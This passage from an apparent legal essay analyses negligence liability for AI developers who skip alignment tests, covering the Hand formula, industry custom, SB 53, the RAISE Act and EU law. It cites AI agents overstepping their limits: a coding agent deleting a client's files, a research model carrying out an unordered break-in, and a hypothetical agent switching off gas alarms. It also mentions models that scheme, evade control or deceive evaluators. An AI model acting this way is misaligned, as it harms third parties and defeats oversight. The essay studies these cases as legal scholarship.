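A very large L can dominate the calculation. A test with a 40% chance of averting a $10 trillion catastrophe is worth $4 million if the catastrophe would otherwise have a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, but only $40,000 if that chance is one in a hundred million. Nobody has the data to choose between these probabilities, so the result depends on which one a person assumes. A plaintiff could use the same reasoning to justify almost any test.

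One reply is that the test must be able to avert that particular catastrophe. The possibility that a model might one day help to cause a pandemic does not help justify the disk-space test, because the test would not detect that danger. Another is that many alignment tests are worth their cost for ordinary harms alone, so a plaintiff who has lost her files has no need to mention pandemics. Where only a remote catastrophe could justify an expensive test, the formula does little more than show how much the result depends on the guess. L is the harm to everyone, including harm the developer could not pay for, so the developer's limited assets do not change the calculation, though they do weaken its incentive to prevent the harm it could not pay for.

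Juries may also give remote dangers less weight than the formula does. In five experiments with 1,046 participants, Jaeger described simple accidents, stated the burden, the probability and the size of the loss, and asked whether the defendant had acted unreasonably. Participants judged defendants more harshly when B was less than P × L, so they weighed costs against benefits to some extent. But they also judged defendants more harshly as the risk increased, whether or not the precaution was worth its cost, and probability had the strongest influence. The effect appeared for property damage and personal injury, and for individuals and companies. It persisted even when participants knew the result of a cost-benefit analysis.

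Jaeger connects this with a rival theory of negligence, based on Kant's moral philosophy, which holds that nobody may impose a significant risk on other people without their consent. In the strictest version of the theory, the cost of the precaution is irrelevant. Real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate together, so they may behave differently from people reading short descriptions. Still, the results suggest that a developer could do worse before a jury than the formula predicts if its agent often causes modest damage, and could do better than predicted if it skipped a test for a terrible but very unlikely harm.

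### Whose costs count

Delaying a model's release for testing can hurt people other than the developer. If the model would help doctors diagnose illness, some patients may suffer because it arrives a week late. Perry (2024), in *Harmful Precautions*, finds that courts and scholars have almost entirely ignored the harm that precautions do to outsiders. One of his examples is a news site that holds back unconfirmed details about an alleged swindler. Holding them back lowers the risk of defaming an innocent person, but if the allegation is true, the swindler may cheat somebody else.

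Counting costs to people other than the developer can reverse the result. Suppose a test would cause a week's delay, costing the developer $3 million and would-be users another $10 million. If the test would prevent $6 million in expected harm, it is worth running when only the developer's costs count, but not when everyone's do. Jaeger notes that scholars disagree about whose costs should count. Ramakrishnan thinks benefits to outsiders are a major reason to prefer negligence to strict liability, which makes a developer pay for all the harm it does even though it can't collect payment for all the good. His example is a model that can find software flaws, which may help defenders more than attackers. He also suggests that judges may sometimes need to dismiss claims early so that the threat of liability doesn't suppress valuable uses.

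It seems right to count these benefits, but a developer should not be able to exaggerate them by counting everything the new model will ever do. If a test delays release by a week, the public loses one week of the new model's improvement over models that are already available. Tests can also benefit outsiders, for instance when a developer publishes a result that helps other companies find the same fault.

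Counting everyone's costs also weakens the most common commercial excuse, that a competitor was about to launch. The family of Adam Raine, the teenager whose suicide led to the suit mentioned earlier, alleges that OpenAI moved up the release of GPT-4o to beat Google by one day and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI maintains that it tested the model thoroughly. If the allegation is true, the burden of proper testing included any business OpenAI would have lost to Google. But in such a race, one company gains much of what the other loses, so the loss to society as a whole is far smaller. A developer that asks the court to count benefits to the public should therefore accept that its lead over a rival counts for little.

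### What judges and juries do with the formula

Gilles reports that standard jury instructions typically leave the formula out, as California's No. 401 does. Jurors also normally return a verdict without giving reasons. Jaeger quotes one scholar who concludes that the formula has played almost no role in the jury decisions that make up American negligence law.

But judges use the same kind of reasoning to decide which cases juries may hear and which verdicts can stand. Gilles reports that court opinions in most states accept balancing costs against risks, and that no state clearly rejects it. In *The American Negligence Rule*, Grady (2019) regards cost-benefit analysis as the main constraint on what juries may find. A developer might therefore persuade a judge to dismiss a claim that it should have run a $100 million test for a far-fetched fault. When the figures are closer, the jury decides,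 and the calculation mainly helps the lawyers and their experts organise the evidence.

Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, reprinted in H2O's online casebook chapter *Breach of Duty*, says that a person is negligent if the person "does not exercise reasonable care under all the circumstances". The primary factors it lists are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions that would eliminate or reduce the risk. These are Hand's three variables, but section 3 doesn't call for multiplying likelihood by severity. Because the list covers only the primary factors, a court may also consider others, such as the benefits to outsiders.

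Under section 3, the photographer does not need to estimate that one job in 50,000 would go wrong. She can instead show that the company knew agents sometimes delete files, that customers would trust this agent with work they could not replace, and that the test would have taken four days. The company can answer with evidence that the test was unreliable, that it duplicated others, or that the delay would have been costly. Both sides would be arguing about the quantities in the formula, but the jury could decide the case without putting a number on any of them.

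## What industry custom proves

Jurors who find it hard to put a value on a test can more easily ask whether other developers run it. Custom, meaning what members of an industry usually do, can help either side. If the photographer shows that every other developer runs the disk-space test, she has good evidence that it is practical and affordable. If the company shows that nobody else runs it, the jury may hesitate to call a whole industry careless. The jury can still do so, because American courts generally treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, not as its definition.

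### The tugs without working radios

Hand gave the best-known statement of this rule in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), fifteen years before he decided the case of the *Anna C*. In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia for the north, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight on March 8 they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale caught them off New Jersey the next day, and the last barge in each tow later sank. The government had broadcast forecasts of increasing winds on March 8, but neither crew heard them. Each tug had a radio owned by its master, but neither worked properly. Four other tugs on the same route had put in at the breakwater. Three of their masters testified, and all three had received a forecast by radio.

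In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp.*, the trial judge, Coxe, held the tugs' owner liable because of custom. One captain had testified that 90% of coastwise tugs carried radios, and Coxe found the practice almost universal. On appeal, Hand also held the owner liable, but he saw "no custom at all", because many of the radios were the masters' own and only one towing company supplied them to its tugs. He reasoned that a radio cost little, was reasonably reliable if kept in repair, and warned of dangers that a tug's crew could learn about in no other way. What most people do is usually prudent, he wrote, but a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

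According to the trial evidence, most tugs had radios, although people often remember this as a case about an industry that had none. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes going without a radio as common practice at the time. The two judges differed over whether the relevant practice was having a radio on board or having an owner who supplied it and kept it working.

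The same ambiguity will arise in alignment testing. The company that built the coding agent can say it tested for misalignment, as other developers do. The photographer will ask how many of those developers test what an agent does when the disk is full. Both may be right about the custom they have in mind, so a judge or jury will have to decide how narrowly to define it.

The conduct of the other four tugs was itself useful evidence. Coxe quoted another judge's remark that a court seldom finds the ordinarily prudent man "in the flesh and close at hand". The equivalent for a developer would be a rival that saw the same behaviour in its own model and held back the release. But two of the three masters who testified had also seen other tugs making for the breakwater, and one admitted that this had influenced him considerably. The four decisions to shelter were therefore not quite independent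 judgments about the weather. Similarly, if four developers adopt a test because a fifth published it, their agreement is weaker evidence that the test is good than if each had chosen it independently.

Later courts have followed Hand. In *Lees v. Carthage College* (2013), a federal appeals court repeated that even formal industry standards do not settle whether a defendant was negligent. Choi applies the same rule to AI developers, who could not defend themselves by pointing to industry standards if the whole industry took too little care.

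*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma 2025) describes a case in which much of an AI field fell short. During the Covid-19 pandemic, developers produced hundreds of tools to diagnose patients or predict the course of the disease, and built, tested and deployed some within four weeks. One review of 62 diagnostic and prognostic models found none fit for clinical use. If custom defined reasonable care, a developer who made the mistakes common in the field would have met the standard.

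### Doctors and the eye test

Medicine is the main exception to Hand's rule. Choi (2024) explains in *AI Malpractice* that a malpractice jury may ask only whether the doctor departed from the profession's customary practice, not whether the custom was reasonable. The parties normally have to prove the custom through expert witnesses. A doctor who follows a recognised minority school of thought meets the standard.

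This standard can be stricter or more lenient than ordinary negligence, because a profession may expect more or less of its members than a jury would. Choi justifies it on the grounds that some patients die and some clients lose their cases however good the work was, and a jury looking back at a bad result can too easily find fault.

In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held ophthalmologists negligent even though they had followed their profession's custom. Barbara Helling had seen them for about nine years before they tested her for glaucoma, which can destroy sight gradually and without obvious symptoms. By then she was 32 and had permanently lost much of her peripheral vision. Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely give the pressure test to patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 people of that age had the disease. The court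 decided the question of negligence itself instead of leaving it to a jury. It relied on Hand's opinion and reasoned that the test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive.

The court didn't state the test's price, and the costs and benefits are closer than its opinion suggests. If the test cost $10, doctors would spend $250,000 on tests for every case they found. If it also gave a false alarm for 2% of healthy patients, about 500 people would need further examination for each true case, adding $25,000 at $50 each. Preventing severe loss of sight may well be worth $275,000. But the total would be higher if doctors had to repeat the test every few years, and some patients would lose sight even after an early diagnosis.

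Critics have similarly complained that the court considered the price of one test and ignored the cost of screening everybody. They also object that it treated the pressure test as decisive. Some people with raised pressure never develop glaucoma, and some people with glaucoma have normal pressure. A profession may have good reasons for its customs that do not emerge at a trial about one injured patient. An alignment test that looks cheap in court may likewise produce hundreds of false alarms that engineers have to investigate.

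Washington's legislature responded in 1975 with a statute that measured doctors by the skill and care "possessed" by others in their profession. The state's supreme court decided in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979) that this wording had not abolished the rule in *Helling*, since doctors may possess more skill than they customarily use. Courts in other states have mostly declined to follow *Helling*, but deference to medical custom has weakened. Choi cites Philip Peters, who argued in a 2000 article that courts were gradually replacing that deference with the ordinary test of reasonable care.

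### Whether alignment testing has a custom

A developer's lawyer would like courts to defer to industry custom, as they do for doctors, but they can do so only if a custom exists. Developers' publications show some agreement on testing, mostly at a general level.

By 2025 several leading developers were testing for misalignment, or for closely related abilities, and publishing the results. In December 2024, OpenAI's system card for its o1 model included tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, for scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own goals). Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, had a long section on alignment that included findings from Apollo, which had advised against releasing an early version of the model. That summer the two companies ran alignment tests on each other's public models and published the results.

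Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 describes a capability evaluation, which tested whether the model had the stealth and situational awareness it would need to deceive its overseers. A model found to lack those capabilities may still lie clumsily or delete a third party's files. A plaintiff who wanted to prove a custom of testing what models tend to do therefore could not simply count the report as another example.

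Companies also differed on whether and when they published model or system cards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its model card some weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. A document that appears after release is weak evidence that anyone considered the test results before deciding to release, although a late or missing document doesn't prove that a company skipped its tests.

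The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven developers in its July 2025 AI Safety Index. The highest overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic. The grades would prove little in court, because they depend on the institute's view of what companies ought to do and rely heavily on what companies disclose. It is more useful that only three of the seven, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm. If fewer than half of the developers in a comparison report a kind of testing, a defendant that skipped it can fairly deny that it was a general custom.

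Industry practice before internal deployment is harder to prove. System cards usually come out with a public release, so they contain little information about models used only internally, such as those behind the Hugging Face break-in. Kierans and colleagues write that developers' testing procedures are often highly opaque, and warn that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods without regulators seeing them. A plaintiff would probably need the companies' internal records, or testimony from people who had worked there, to prove what developers usually do at this stage.

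According to METR's risk report of May 2026, the companies that reported misconduct by their models had either looked for it or noticed it during use. This is good evidence that the industry knew of the problem, but much weaker evidence that it had a common way of testing for it.

Choi sees some reasons to expect agreement eventually, because commercial developers use similar methods and the community building these models is small. But he also notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology acknowledged, in its AI Risk Management Framework, a lack of consensus on how to measure AI risks reliably. Developers may agree that they should test for deception and still disagree about which test detects it and what result should stop a release.

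The relevant custom is also the one that existed when the developer released the model, because methods change from one model to the next. Coxe was careful to find that radio was no longer new or untried in March 1928, when the tugs sailed. Hand was less careful, observing in 1932 that a tug could "now" get a suitable radio at small cost. Evidence from 2025 would help to show that a company releasing a model in late 2026 had long known how to test for misalignment, but it could not show which tests had become usual by then.

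### The case for a professional standard

Some scholars would nevertheless let experts set the standard, as they do in medicine. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi argues that this makes sense for an occupation when three conditions hold: the work depends on judgement because the science is uncertain, it sometimes causes serious harm even when people do it competently, and society needs it anyway.

Choi thought in 2024 that AI did not yet clearly meet the last condition. He compared AI to early aviation. Lawyers saw the promise of air travel, but they classed flying as an unusually dangerous activity and made operators pay for crashes regardless of fault until aircraft became safer and more common. Choi would likewise start with strict liability for AI. Once society depended on AI, he would apply the professional standard to matters on which experts could not agree, and ordinary reasonable care to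 the rest.

Dependence on AI has grown since then, and Ramakrishnan describes models already working as programmers, research assistants and customer-service agents. Their usefulness does not show that society needs each new model by a certain date. A developer can usually keep selling its current model while it tests the next one, whereas a surgeon often has to operate before all the facts are in.

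Scientific uncertainty is a better argument for deferring to experts on alignment testing. Choi considers AI testing more orderly than conventional software testing, but calls it "not yet a mature science". A developer can run a model on data held back from training and measure how often it is right. This works for a model that sorts X-ray images into healthy and diseased, because somebody knows the correct answers. It is much harder for a model that writes new text or carries out a long task. Alignment testing mostly has this harder problem, because testers must first decide what counts as misbehaviour.

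In his later essay, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi is more favourable to the professional standard and calls it arguably the better fit for AI, because practices are changing quickly and he doubts that a single idea of reasonable conduct could cover so many kinds of company and product. He also expects the standard to inform the public, since experts would have to explain the industry's customs in court, including some practices that companies now keep to themselves. Courts could still hold companies liable without expert testimony for practices that were obviously bad.

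Sharma wants to go further and license AI engineers. They would have to train, show competence and follow technical and ethical rules, and they could lose their licence if they broke the rules. In return, the customary standard would protect a careful engineer from a jury that distrusted experts. Sharma thinks a licence would also help engineers refuse when employers want them to cut corners, just as a hospital cannot order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them badly.

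One of Sharma's proposals would directly affect testing. In 1981 a walkway collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers decided that the engineer whose seal approved the final design was responsible for all of it, including parts that others had worked on. Sharma would apply this rule to whoever gives final approval to an AI product, and she explicitly includes red-teaming in that person's responsibilities. Under her proposal, someone at the company that built the coding agent would have had to take responsibility for releasing it without the disk-space test.

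### No licence and very few firms

A court is unlikely to apply the professional standard to AI developers today, because they have no licensing system. Sharma herself expects courts to refuse it until one exists. Choi disagrees that a licence is necessary. He points out that courts first applied the standard to doctors when medicine had little prestige and doctors were fighting among themselves. But he acknowledges that the American Law Institute's recent Restatement on economic harm defines professionals partly by traits such as formal education and licensing. A judge who followed it would probably side with Sharma, even if Choi is right about the history.

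Licensing would also leave gaps in testing and research, the areas that matter most here. Sharma would let the licensing board decide whether testing a model counts as AI engineering. She would exempt people who explore the technology in research laboratories, reasoning that they are not building systems for the public. The OpenAI staff who ran the research models behind the Hugging Face break-in might therefore not have needed a licence.

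The more serious objection is that the defendants would set the standard. Medical practitioners work for thousands of employers, so a patient can usually find an expert with no stake in the result. Ramakrishnan describes a frontier dominated by a handful of companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). If most of them stopped running an expensive test, skipping it would become the custom, and each could cite the others in its defence. Competition to release first could have the same effect without any agreement between them.

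Sharma acknowledges the danger of self-interest, noting that medical boards have often failed to discipline bad doctors and have made it needlessly hard to enter the profession. She would give half the seats on the AI board to people from outside the practice, and perhaps give enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. These measures might keep engineers from protecting their own interests, but they would do less to restrain the companies, which decide how many staff and how much computing time a test gets. A custom that grew out of the companies' budgets would be evidence of what they were willing to pay for, and only indirectly of what engineers thought was safe.

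Choi adds that it is odd to trust the AI field to govern itself when many of its leading figures have warned that the technology could threaten humanity. His reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, sees merit in both standards. The professional standard would give legal force to the principles of people in the field who want better practices, while ordinary reasonable care might expose developers to far greater liability.

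For alignment testing, ordinary reasonable care seems the better standard at present because it lets a jury listen to experts without being bound by what a few companies do. The main argument against it is that jurors may misunderstand difficult technical decisions. A judge can partly address that concern by requiring expert evidence and rejecting claims that no reasonable jury could accept.

### Whether the most careful developer binds the rest

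Suppose only one developer runs the disk-space test. The photographer's lawyer could then quote Hand, who wrote that when some people in a trade have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that "they were right, and the others too slack". Taken literally, this would let the most cautious company set the standard for everyone.

Hand almost certainly did not mean that. He had already explained why the radio was worth having, and he limited his conclusion to the vessels in the case. A tug pulling a half-mile line of heavy barges cannot manoeuvre easily and has to avoid weather that other ships could face. He did not decide what a sturdier vessel might need. By the same reasoning, a test that is essential for an agent with access to other people's files may be unnecessary for a model that only answers questions.

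Even one company's practice can show that a test is possible and what it costs a business of that kind. If the company has published its method and the faults it found, its rivals will struggle to argue that they could not have known about them. But the practice does not show that the test is worth its cost to every company. A company may test more than the law requires because its customers are nervous or because it has computing power to spare.

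The test also has to be available to other developers, just as any tug owner could have bought a radio. A rival cannot adopt a method that its inventor keeps secret, and Choi's exception for cutting-edge research would cover a very new one. If Anthropic published a new test in October, a competitor that released a model in November without using it would have a fair excuse. The excuse would be much weaker a year later, especially if the test was cheap and had found serious faults in several models.

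The company had put the disk-space test in its own programme, so the photographer doesn't need to show that a rival ran it. The company can't easily call the test exotic or impractical when its own engineers had planned to run it. Neither a company's internal rules nor its industry's customs fix the legal standard, and treating every broken rule as negligence would give companies a reason to write fewer rules. But on the figures used earlier, the test was worth far more than the staff time it needed. If it would not have delayed the launch, evidence that no other developer ran it should not excuse the company.

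## What statutes and published safety frameworks add

A jury can find that a whole industry's custom is careless, but a statute can limit the jury's freedom to decide what care requires. When a legislature has required a precaution and somebody is hurt because the defendant left it out, most American courts treat the violation itself as a breach of the duty of care, a rule called negligence per se. This rule would help the photographer a great deal, because she would no longer have to prove that a reasonable company would have run the disk-space test. But she would need a statute that required the test, and the two main state laws on frontier models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, mostly concern what developers must publish.

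### How breaking a statute proves negligence

In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a car hit a buggy on a dark road and killed the buggy's driver, who was driving without the lights a New York statute required. The trial judge let the jury decide how much the missing lights mattered to fault. The state's highest court held that driving without them was negligence in itself, and that the jury should have considered only whether it had contributed to the collision.

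California states the rule as a presumption in section 669 of its Evidence Code. The plaintiff must show that the defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation, and that the violation caused her injury. She must also show that the lawmakers meant to prevent the kind of accident that injured her, and to protect a class of people that includes her. The defendant can then rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a prudent person who wanted to obey the law might reasonably have done.

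Many claims fail because the statute was not meant to prevent the kind of accident that occurred. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner carried sheep without the pens that the law required, and a storm washed the animals overboard. Pens would have saved them, but Parliament had required pens to stop disease from spreading, so the owner of the sheep could not rely on the violation. English courts now treat breach of a statute as a separate claim, which succeeds only if Parliament intended to let individuals sue.

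Obeying a statute does not prove that a defendant was careful. A driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog may still be negligent, because the limit sets only a minimum standard of care. Research on the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, which Kierans and colleagues cite, found that Japan's nuclear industry followed formal compliance procedures while managers overlooked uncomfortable facts about safety. A developer that has filed every required document could likewise have tested its model badly.

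### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, which is a policy on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. About every three months, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

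The RAISE Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of this. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten matters | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten matters |
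| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Right of victims to sue under the act | None created | Expressly none created |

Neither law names a test that developers must run or a result that should stop a release. Both require a framework to cover how the developer identifies *capabilities* that could pose a catastrophic risk, which is done through capability evaluations. The only one of the ten matters that clearly concerns misalignment is the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. A developer could therefore write a framework that satisfies most of the list while doing very little to test how its models tend to behave.

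Earlier versions of California's SB 53 would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to hire an outside auditor every year, but the legislature dropped both requirements (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). Another California bill, SB 1047, would have imposed a statutory duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A California Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

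Developers still owe the ordinary duty of care despite the veto. SB 53 preserves existing rights and remedies, and the legislature wrote in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks. New York's act has almost the same two passages. Such a finding doesn't create a duty, but it makes it harder to argue that legislators meant disclosure requirements to replace the duty of care.

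### Which harms the two laws cover

Both acts define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

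That last category resembles the duty Ramakrishnan proposes, since both depend on comparing a model's behaviour with human crime. The acts also include intangible property, so a court applying them would not have to decide whether the photographer's pictures are physical objects.

She would still gain nothing from either act. Deleting a folder causes far less than $1 billion in damage, and a developer doesn't have to include the disk-space test in a framework about catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face comes closer, because it was a cyberattack that no human had ordered, but the known losses were also far below the threshold.

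A harder case would be one in which a hazard that could cause a catastrophe causes a smaller accident. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test before each release whether the model disables safety monitoring, but skips the test once to save time. An agent running on the model then switches off the gas alarms at a chemical plant to finish a job without interruptions, and three workers die.

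The developer has violated SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. The workers are members of the public, whom the act is supposed to protect. But the developer would argue that three deaths are not the kind of harm the legislature had in mind, just as the drowning of the sheep in *Gorris* was not. The families would reply that the act is meant to prevent a risk, and that a leak on a busier day could have killed sixty people. They could add that the act requires developers to report any loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even if it hurts only one person.

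I expect judges to disagree about this, but the families' argument seems stronger when the same failure could easily have killed many more people. It would be weak if, for example, the model had given one patient the wrong dose, because that accident could hardly have become a catastrophe.

### Whether a duty to publish can become a duty to test

Even if the harm is of the right kind, a victim would struggle to show that a developer's failure to publish its test results, which violates SB 53, caused her injury. Similarly, if a law required restaurants to post their cleaning schedules, a restaurant that posted nothing would break the law, but the missing notice would not make any customer ill.

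Now suppose the restaurant must also follow the schedule it posts. Skipping a cleaning could make someone ill, so causation is no longer a problem. But a restaurant that promised to clean daily would have a stricter legal duty than one that promised to clean weekly. SB 53 and the RAISE Act work the same way, because each developer must comply with a framework it wrote itself.

A developer could therefore argue that negligence per se should not apply. Courts defer to a statute because the legislature has decided what care requires, and here the legislature left that decision to the company. The victim could answer that section 669 requires only the violation of a statute, and SB 53 makes it a violation to depart from the framework. The wording favours the victim, but the developer's argument better fits the purpose of the rule. Legislators also removed the passage on testing procedures during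 drafting, which helps the developer.

Only the Attorney General can collect California's civil penalty, but a victim can still bring an ordinary negligence claim and rely on section 669 to use the violation as proof of breach. Her position is weaker in New York, because the RAISE Act expressly creates no private right of action and New York courts have sometimes refused to let plaintiffs use negligence per se to get around such a provision. Even if a court rejects negligence per se, a victim in either state can bring a negligence claim and offer the violation as evidence of breach, which the jury may accept or reject.

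### When a developer breaks its own promise

If breaking a promise were enough to establish breach of duty, a developer that promised six alignment tests and ran five would be negligent, while a rival that promised two and ran both might not be, even though it ran fewer tests.

In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), the Supreme Court of Indiana considered whether a company's own rules show what ordinary care requires. A customer had slipped on a puddle at a store, and the trial judge told the jury that Wal-Mart's employee manuals tended to show what the company recognised as ordinary care. The supreme court ordered a new trial because a company may ask more of its staff than the law does and should not be penalised for it. California courts have let juries hear a defendant's safety rules as evidence of what care requires, without treating those rules as binding.

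How much a broken promise in a safety framework proves depends on why the developer broke it. If its engineers replaced the promised test with a better one, the breach proves little. If a manager cancelled the test to meet a launch date, a jury could reasonably take the developer's earlier judgement that the test was needed as the more honest one.

SB 53 also lets the developer revise its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Publication can come after the model's release, so the public may learn too late that the developer has dropped a test. Still, a jury could assess the written justification, and a developer that quietly skipped the test would have to explain why it never wrote a justification.

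SB 53 requires large developers to have a safety framework, which makes it harder for them to promise nothing. But a company can still write one so vague that nobody can tell whether it has complied. New York's requirement for detail should make that harder. Developers also have reasons to be specific, because customers and governments want to know what the developers test.

Penalties alone will not always make a developer follow its own framework. On the earlier figures, a four-day delay would cost the company about $1.7 million. If its framework had promised the test it skipped, paying California's maximum penalty of $1 million would have been cheaper than waiting. New York's $3 million penalty for a repeated violation would make waiting cheaper, as would a modest chance of losing a large negligence suit in which the broken promise was evidence.

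### Voluntary standards as evidence

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It divides an institution's work on AI risk into governing, mapping, measuring and managing. Kierans and colleagues argue that such texts already have legal force, because custom alone does not settle what is reasonable.

The NIST framework is voluntary, so a jury can disregard it. But a plaintiff could use it to show that the need to test a system before deployment, and regularly afterwards, was well known. She could not use the framework to show that a developer should have chosen one test for deception over another, because NIST deliberately avoided writing a checklist. Kierans and colleagues want the framework to be more demanding. Among other things, they would have companies record how and why they traded one risk against another.

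The NIST framework may help careful defendants more than it helps plaintiffs. Kierans and colleagues cite nuclear security research, based on work with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that a company can significantly reduce its exposure to liability by keeping thorough records of how it governs its risks. A developer that can show what it measured, who reviewed the result and why it went ahead is in a much better position than one that only announces its support for the framework.

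The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is much more specific about misalignment. Developers can voluntarily use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. The code lists loss of control among the risks that signatories must assess. It also tells them to consider a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, and to reduce the chance that the model deceives its evaluators.

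The EU's code of practice comes closest of these texts to requiring alignment testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The code would not bind an American court, but a developer that runs the recommended tests to satisfy European regulators will find it hard to convince a California jury that they are impractical. Meta could argue that it never accepted the code, but its refusal would not show that the tests were unreasonable.

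### Laws that change liability itself

Some statutes change what a victim has to prove but do not prescribe any tests. Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy for the harm. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system, so it would bind the web designer as well as the developer of the coding agent.

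The section does not make defendants liable without fault. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame another person's carelessness. The developer's testing therefore remains central, because a company that tested thoroughly and found nothing has a better argument that it could not have foreseen the accident. New York's RAISE Act has a different kind of provision, which leaves a large developer free to argue that another person, entity or "factor" was responsible. It neither creates a defence based on autonomy nor rules one out.

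The EU has made a larger change with its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Under a rule similar to negligence per se, a court must presume a defect if the product violated mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered.

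The directive covers the loss of data, except data used for professional purposes. If the photographer lived in France, she could not claim under it for her professional archive and would have to rely on French fault-based law instead. A hobbyist who lost nine years of family pictures could claim under the directive.

Testing matters under the directive mainly because of a defence that lets a manufacturer avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is objective, so what the company itself knew does not matter. The defence would fail for the developer of the coding agent, because a simple test could have revealed the fault. It might succeed for a developer whose model had a tendency that no known method could detect, unless the country had excluded the defence for that kind of product.

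The relevant knowledge also includes what scientists learn while the product remains under the manufacturer's control. A developer that hosts its model and keeps updating it may therefore have to retest it as methods improve. A company that has released the weights and no longer controls the model would have a stronger case for being judged by the methods available at release.

The directive does not help victims of accidents that happen before a product reaches the market, such as the Hugging Face break-in. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission abandoned it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about renewed calls for such a law after incidents that included harm during testing. For now, claims outside the directive depend on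 each member state's law.

### The federal proposals

Congress has not passed a law on liability for frontier models, but several members have proposed one. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The following month, Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released an outline for AI safety legislation (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It has since become a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act.

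*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the SAFE AI Act the strongest of three frontier AI bills now before Congress. The Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment, and would require models to meet federal safety standards. A victim could base a negligence per se claim on such a binding standard much more easily than on SB 53, because the government, not the developer, would have decided what was safe enough.

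The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, as in the photographer's case. If the final text imposed this liability regardless of care, it would be a form of strict liability, and her dispute with the company over the skipped test would no longer matter. However, the bill has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

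The other two bills would do less to settle the standard of care. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations to check models. Unless Congress provided otherwise, a developer whose model was approved could still be negligent, for example if it had noticed a fault that the checkers missed. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three bills would override stronger state laws.

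### Certified testing in exchange for protection from suits

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the White House in 2025, has proposed that governments license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that meet them. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse of a model, but would lose that protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The government could withdraw the licence of a certifier that ignored violations.

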